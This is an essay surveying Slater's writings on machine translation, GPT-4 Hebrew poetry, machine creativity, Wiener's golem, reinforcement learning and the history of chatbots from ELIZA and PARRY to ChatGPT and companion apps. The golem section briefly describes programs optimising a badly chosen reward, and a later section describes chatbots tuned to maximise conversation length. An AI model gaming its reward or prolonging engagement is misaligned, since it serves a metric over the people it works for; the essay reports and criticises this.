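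The systems Long tested worked sentence by sentence, so their error rates are weak evidence about large language models, which can process whole chapters. These models learn many languages together and do not need an English original to produce Russian. Slater's charge applies to them in a weaker form, because English makes up so much of most models' training text that it may regain the position Weaver gave it in his letter.

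### Poems that readers can't tell apart

In 2018 Slater wrote that "little has changed" since the days of mechanical substitution. Slater's example was a 2015 program that composed poems by filling a grid with words that met certain constraints. Slater compared the results of such experiments to the legendary machine translation that turned "the spirit is willing, but the flesh is weak" into a remark about good vodka and bad meat. But in June 2022, Robert-Foley put that proverb through 25 languages on the translation service DeepL and back into English, and it came out as "The mind is ready, but the body is not."

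The judgement on poems is now out of date too. In *Creating a digital poet*, Tohar, Hayat and Leshem (2026) coached the language model GPT-4 in Hebrew free verse for seven months, without retraining it. In each session they introduced a principle, criticised the model's drafts and asked for revisions, and the model then summarised the lesson for later use. Fifty humanities students and graduates then judged six poems each, three by the model and three by established poets. They identified the poets' work as human 54 per cent of the time (81 of 150 judgements) and the model's as human 52 per cent (78 of 150), both consistent with guessing.

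The test was small, and the gap, estimated at two percentage points, could be as large as fourteen. The researchers also selected the model's poems, partly to avoid near-duplicates, and used free verse because they had failed to teach GPT-4 consistent rhyme and metre. They did not ask which poems were better. Still, trained readers failed to detect which poems were the machine's, and GPT-4 was an old model by 2026.

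The result gives Slater's conclusion some support, since readers accepted poems as human that no person had composed line by line. But the seven months of coaching put a good deal of human intention into the poems, so they are hardly a case of language writing by itself.

### Who has used the essay

Robert-Foley has used Slater's essay the most, calling it "crucial for my thinking". She takes up Slater's use of literature to test machine translation, and Slater's question of whether theories of the death of the author have also meant the death of the translator. *Experimental Translation* defends deliberately strange translations as a way to examine, and often resist, what machines do to language. Robinson's review of the book lists Slater's essay among its references.

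Mitchell and Raley present the essay as a contrast between machine translation, which imposes one language while appearing to serve many, and literary programs that serve as criticism of this fantasy. This contrast is neater than Slater's own account, in which Lutz's criticism may have been accidental. They pair the essay with Nick Montfort's reconstruction of a 1961 sentence generator by Yngve, the researcher who had called separate languages a luxury. Montfort finds closer ties between literature and engineering than Slater does, and credits Yngve with having "fired a poetic probe into language". Long discusses much of the same material but doesn't cite Slater.

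## What does Slater say about chatbots and machines that create?

Slater ended the translation essay by doubting that poems depend on human intention. Three later works extend the inquiry to machines that make art, play games and converse. "Automating Origination" is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020). "The Golem and the Game of Automation" was a conference paper and a talk in 2021. The essay "Chatbots" appeared in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

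### Can a machine originate anything?

The title of the handbook chapter recalls a remark Ada Lovelace made in 1843 about Charles Babbage's plans for a mechanical computer. She said that the machine couldn't originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing restated this as the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, and replied that machines often surprised him.

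The handbook's online reading list for Slater's chapter includes a 2021 article by Sylvie Delacroix, who thinks Turing's version loses something, because a machine can surprise people without originating anything. For Delacroix, an original act makes people question how they understand themselves, and others who share their culture can interpret it. The list also includes a collection of anecdotes about programs that evolve. In one well-known case, researchers selected simulated creatures for speed and got tall ones that fell over. Both Turing and Lovelace could have cited this case, because nobody had expected the result but the program had followed its instructions exactly.

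Because some of the works on the list are newer than the chapter, the list is a better guide to the debate than to Slater's position. Slater lectured on the same theme at Lawrence Technological University (LTU) in Michigan on 12 October 2021, according to LTU's *AI and Creativity* (2021). The abstract, LTU's *Creativity and AI*, starts with the observation that art has historically owed part of its social value to the belief that somebody originated it, and that art made with AI had begun to sell for high prices. (Christie's sold a portrait made with a neural network for $432,500 in 2018.) In *Post-Automation Poetics*, Slater makes a related point about the computer poems of the early Cold War, which often helped to advertise the power of computers.

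Slater recommended that researchers in computational creativity, who build programs to make art or solve problems inventively, pay more attention to what is nonhuman about the results. GPT-4's Hebrew poems passed the usual test because readers took them for human work. Slater's advice implies a different test, under which a poem no person would have written might be more interesting.

The abstract also describes AI as a technology that "in many senses, invents itself". This is true of a neural network's internal numbers, which the training process sets rather than a person. It is less true of the data, the design and the goal, which people still chose in 2021.

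### Wiener's golem

In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure brought to life by magic. It serves its maker, and in some versions it runs out of control. In his short 1964 book *God and Golem, Inc*, Wiener used the golem as an image for machines that learn. Slater's paper on the subject appeared in the proceedings of an engineering conference in July 2021, and Slater gave a talk with the same title at the university's Centre for Ethics that October.

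The abstract of the talk, Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto's *The Golem and the Game of Automation* (2021), connects Wiener's writings with reinforcement learning, which trains a program by means of rewards. At each step the program observes its situation, acts, and receives a number as a reward. It gradually learns a rule for choosing actions that makes the total of its future rewards as large as possible. That total is usually

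*G* = *r*₁ + *γr*₂ + *γ*²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the next reward and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9, a win worth 10 points three moves from now counts as 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 points. Nobody has to tell the program which moves were good, because it finds out by playing. Games suit this method, since the rules are fixed, the score is clear, and a program can play millions of times.

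Slater takes the phrase "significant game" from Wiener, who used it in a question about religion. If God is all-powerful, a contest between God and the Devil is a sham, because the result was never in doubt. Wiener asked whether any creator could play a significant game with a creature it had made, and thought that game-playing machines offered a modest version of the question that people could answer. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts program that learned to beat him, so his games against it were significant in Wiener's sense.

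Wiener had the same worry. In his 1960 article *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he warned that people might not understand how a machine had performed a task until long after it had finished, when their criticism would come too late to prevent a disaster. Nobody has a complete theory of war or business that would let them work through every possibility in advance, as a player can in noughts and crosses.

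Slater calls Wiener's idea prescient, and it did anticipate how programs now learn. But games leave out half of the golem's problem, because in chess the maker wants the program to win and rewards it for winning. Wiener also liked the story of the monkey's paw, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Their mistake was in the wish itself, and a program trained on a badly chosen reward can go wrong in the same way, as the falling creatures did. More practice only makes it better at the wrong thing. AI researchers use the term "alignment" for the task of getting a machine to pursue what people want. The word doesn't appear in the abstract, but this talk comes closer to the subject than Slater's other public statements.

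### Colby's neurotics and Weizenbaum's ELIZA

In *Chatbots*, Slater (2022) also looks at the decades after the war, this time at psychology. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the best-known early chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. Slater thinks histories of ELIZA overlook the influence of Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had come to doubt psychoanalysis and taken up computing.

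Colby wanted to simulate how people form beliefs and act on them. At a conference at Princeton in 1962, he described a model in which beliefs were the smallest units, each both an idea and an emotion. The model grouped related beliefs into lists called complexes. A list about a father, for example, could contain both "I must love Father" and "Father left me", and a program could then try to deal with the conflict. Slater stresses that this went against the behaviourist psychologists of the time, who avoided talk of inner beliefs, and most computer scientists, who modelled thought as logic. Colby concluded that a convincing imitation of conversation would need to include people's irrationality.

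The clearest result was PARRY, which Colby and two colleagues described in 1971. PARRY imitated a paranoid patient. It kept running scores for states such as fear, anger and mistrust. A threatening question raised these scores, which changed its answers.

ELIZA looked for a keyword in what the user typed and applied a rule attached to that word. In Weizenbaum's example, the user types "my mother takes care of me". The program recognises "mother" as a family member, keeps the words after it, changes "me" to "you", and adds a stock opening to produce "Who else in your family takes care of you". It needs no information about mothers or care to do this.

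Slater is partly right that Colby preceded Weizenbaum. Colby was first in print, with an account of a simulated neurosis in 1963, while Weizenbaum's article on ELIZA came out in January 1966. But Slater concedes in a footnote that ELIZA may have been the first program to run, and that Colby's own group alluded to this in 1966. The comparison is also inexact because Colby's 1963 paper described a simulation of a disturbed mind, whereas ELIZA was a chatbot.

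Weizenbaum and Colby knew each other, so influence is plausible, but the only evidence Slater offers for it is the order of publication. *Beyond humanism* (2024), an article on people's relations with chatbots, quotes at length Weizenbaum's practical reason for imitating a psychiatric interview. A psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without seeming ignorant of boats, so the setting excused the program's lack of knowledge.

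Slater also describes ELIZA as an imitation of psychoanalysis, "specifically the methods of Carl Rogers". But Rogers founded a rival to psychoanalysis, in which the therapist accepts what clients say and often repeats it back to them. This is evidence against a direct influence of Colby on ELIZA, because Colby's model consisted of a theory of people's hidden beliefs, and a program can repeat people's words without one.

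The line of descent is even less direct after the 1960s. Slater traces Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri back to these programs, which they clearly resemble in form. Large language models, however, are technically closer to Shannon's experiments of 1948 than to ELIZA's handwritten rules or Colby's complexes. Their clearest similarity to ELIZA is in how people respond to them.

### From the couch to the shop

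Slater's main claim is that the chatbot moved "from the therapeutic to the transactional". Colby had no interest in website traffic or in automating service jobs. Slater writes that by 2022, voice assistants were answering people's questions while profiling them as customers and steering them towards products.

The economic part of Slater's argument relies on the political theorist Jodi Dean, who wrote in 2009 about "communicative capitalism". Dean argued that a message's purpose now matters less than its value as something that circulates. An angry post about a new law, for instance, may persuade nobody, yet it earns the platform money by keeping people on the site. Posting also makes the author feel they have taken part in politics.

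Slater sees the chatbot as a central example of this economy because bots "impersonate the community they transmit". When a thousand automated accounts repeat a slogan, a reader sees what looks like public opinion. Users can also influence chatbots. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a nineteen-year-old woman, and within hours users had taught it to talk like a neo-Nazi.

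The essay's best evidence is that in 2018 a Microsoft team defined a social chatbot's success as the number of conversational turns per session. Because this measures a conversation's length and not whether it did any good, a program that keeps a lonely user typing would score higher than one that tells the user to ring a friend.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. Slater writes that "scrupulously attentive listening" produces recommendations that match conversations people have just had on the phone or at home, but cites no source. Companies can often guess what people have been discussing from their searches, purchases and location, and people remember the lucky guesses. Slater also attributes to the economist Gary Becker the idea that consumers produce desire. In Becker's theory, they produce satisfaction by combining what they buy with their own time, as when a family turns groceries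 into dinner. He treated tastes as largely fixed, so his theory gives little support to the argument that machines manufacture wants.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within months OpenAI was selling subscriptions to it. This partly confirms Slater's account, because the essay describes companies as already making money from "the conversation as such", which is what subscribers pay for. But a subscription doesn't need to lead to another purchase, so it fits less well with Slater's picture of the chatbot as a go-between for people and the marketplace.

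Therapy gave way to commerce less neatly than the essay suggests. Slater acknowledges in a footnote that research on therapeutic chatbots had revived. *Beyond humanism* describes a market in which therapy and companionship are hard to tell apart. Rogers's method, which was used in ELIZA as a convenience, has become a selling point. The homepage of the companion app Replika displayed a newspaper's statement that the app's positive feedback followed Rogers's approach. A company that sells a "companion" can also avoid the regulatory approval it would need for a treatment.

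Slater also argues that "chatbots do not outmode the humans with whom they communicate". A business needs its customers, so it has good reason to keep them talking. This is true of people as consumers, but most consumers also work, and those who lose jobs to chatbots are often the people who used to talk to customers, such as call-centre agents. Chatbots can now also do some of the work of the people using them. A programmer can converse with a language model that writes code, and a student can have ChatGPT write an essay in the student's place. Slater's further point, that chatbots slowly change what people expect from conversation, doesn't depend on the claim about jobs.

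### Conversation without any Other

Slater ends the essay by saying that talk with a machine lacks "alterity", or otherness. Philosophers use "the Other" for a person one can't fully know or control. Slater calls the separation between people both "merciful" and "threatening". Other people may misunderstand, disagree or leave, and their approval means something partly because they could have withheld it.

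A chatbot can supply approval more reliably than any group of people. Slater sees a paradox here, because the program makes users feel recognised as persons although nobody considers it a person. These exchanges are "more consumed than participated in" and encourage a wish for "conversation without any Other".

*Beyond humanism* disputes the common view that the "Eliza effect", people's tendency to credit a program with human understanding, is a delusion. It argues that companies usually advertise their companion chatbots as artificial, and that users form attachments even though they know what they are talking to.

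It re-examines Weizenbaum's own stories. His secretary had watched him build ELIZA for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording everyone's conversations, people accused him of spying on their intimate thoughts. Weizenbaum took this as evidence of "powerful delusional thinking". But ELIZA's users were objecting to Weizenbaum reading their conversations. They could do that without believing the program was alive, just as people hide diaries without believing that diaries are alive. Companies' storage of chats has since made the objection look sensible.

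The article takes its alternative from Donna Haraway, a theorist of science who has written about living with animals. Haraway discusses the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who found himself naked in front of his cat, which led him to reflect on philosophy and "the animal". She complains that he never became curious about what the cat was doing. The article calls for similar curiosity about chatbots. Its main example is Julie, who turned to a chatbot called Navi during a mental health crisis, and it argues that such relationships may involve pleasure, play or even healing.

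This is a strong reply to Weizenbaum but a weaker one to Slater, who doesn't say that users are deluded. A person can know that a companion is a program and still come to prefer it because it never objects. The comparison with the cat also supports Slater in one respect, because a cat has wants of its own and may walk away, while a company can adjust a chatbot to suit its customers and keep them paying. Julie's story shows that a conversation of this kind may matter a great deal to someone in distress, and Slater says little about such people in the essay. But one account from a podcast can't show how often chatbots help or make things worse.

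### Talks since 2023

Slater's public remarks since ChatGPT's release have mostly concerned originality. At a symposium on education in April 2023, Slater described a feedback loop in which users' questions and replies go back into the system and improve it, whether or not the users intend this, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Thinking inside and outside AI*. The day after the symposium, OpenAI introduced a setting to keep conversations out of training, which made it easier for users who found the setting to avoid contributing.

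Slater also said that ChatGPT's task was "maximizing similarity" and therefore, to some extent, "minimizing originality". The first phrase is close to a technical description of training, which raises the probability that the model gives to the word a human writer actually used. If that probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the word's information, in Shannon's sense, falls from three bits to one. Lutz's program, by contrast, gave "no village is late" the same chance as any other sentence.

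The second half doesn't quite follow, because a perfect imitation of human writing would be original as often as human writers are. A system is less original when it favours the most likely words, or when its makers train it further on answers that people rate highly, since raters may prefer the familiar. Slater's qualifier, "to some extent", allows for this.

Slater turned to images in a February 2024 lecture at Humber College in Toronto. *When art intersects with Artificial Intelligence* (Humber News, 2024) reports that Slater discussed the painter Johannes Vermeer and Walter Benjamin, the critic from the Rukeyser essay. Benjamin had argued in the 1930s that photography and film changed art because a copy lacks the original's unique place in time and space. Image generators complicate his argument because their pictures may have no original. Slater asked whether they revive the old problem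 of mechanical reproduction, and whether art will keep finding new niches, like an ecosystem, or shrink to a "monoculture".

Slater told the audience that "Generative AI is not a tool, but a machine" and warned that people's sense of reality could come to depend on what such machines produce. Slater also called the making of art "essentially human". When someone asked what separates an artist from an AI, Slater answered that enjoyment makes art human, as long as the work also challenges people. By that standard, a generated picture could count as human art, and its humanity would come from its viewers. This answer fits the doubts about authors' intentions that Slater raises in the translation essay better than it fits the remark that making art is essentially human.

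Neither report mentions Slater discussing alignment, catastrophic risk or AI regulation. Slater's published question to Ted Chiang was on a different subject, whether people have long been cyborgs.
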